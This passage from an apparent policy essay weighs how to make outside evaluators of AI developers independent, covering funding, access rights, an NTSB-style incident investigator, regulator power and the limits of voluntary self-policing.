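| Several overseers without a shared funder or gatekeeper | The effect of one evaluator's failure | Gaps between their tasks |
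| Rewards and rules matched to the stakes | The gain from silence | False alarms and delay |
| Citizens' bodies with powers of their own | Developers' influence over the rules | Reliance on experts for technical facts |

For an evaluator paid like Accenture, independent funding and a ban on side business would probably help soonest. For METR, a right of access matters most. These measures would achieve little if no one had to act on the findings, so the findings would have to go to an authority that can restrict a model.

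### Would more independence make oversight worse?

Sceptics can point out that nobody has shown an embedded evaluator softening a finding to please a developer, but most of these programmes began only in the autumn of 2026, so there has been little time to catch one.

A more practical objection is that independent overseers may have less expertise. People who understand the newest models have often worked with the companies that build them, so strict rules on past jobs could exclude the best investigators. Companies may also tell a trusted guest things they would tell an official only after a lawyer had checked them. Government inspectors could also be slow, and a model may be out of date before they finish their report.

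Developers' own terms create some of these drawbacks. Reuters reported that the measures under discussion included barring an evaluator who works inside one company from working at another at the same time. That would protect trade secrets, but it would spread scarce experts more thinly and make each evaluator more dependent on one host. A regulator could instead let experts with industry experience take part, publish their interests, and keep them out of decisions about former employers. It could also keep the voluntary programmes for quick questions and use compulsory powers only when a developer refused to answer or after a serious incident.

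A strong AI regulator would itself hold concentrated power. It might see the most capable models before anyone else, and an official could threaten to delay a company's product to win a concession, as the Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic suggests. Andrew Ferguson, who leads the Federal Trade Commission's investigation, has warned of the opposite danger, that companies will use safety concerns to win rules that keep out competitors.

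Dividing the powers would reduce both risks. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes, can obtain evidence and publish its conclusions but can't punish an airline or change a rule. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes a similar proposal, in which companies would log incidents and independent researchers would investigate the worst ones, or at least review the investigation. An AI investigator with a legal right to evidence but no power to license models would be less useful to an ambitious official. Another agency would have to enforce the investigator's recommendations, and the courts could review the actions of both. That agency might ignore the recommendations, but the investigator could at least make this public.

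Voluntary schemes may be all governments and companies can agree on in the near future. Trump has praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing", and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Voluntary programmes have produced information that no law required, and their terms can improve. Reuters' sources said Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, but ten days later Anthropic announced that METR would publish its own results.

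The danger is that a weak scheme satisfies the demand for a stronger one, which was Richard Olney's reason for keeping the railway commission. Developers who want to show that their programmes are different could give up some control without waiting for a law. They could publish their contracts with evaluators, let an outside body decide disputes over redactions, and sign multi-year agreements that they can't cancel after a critical report.
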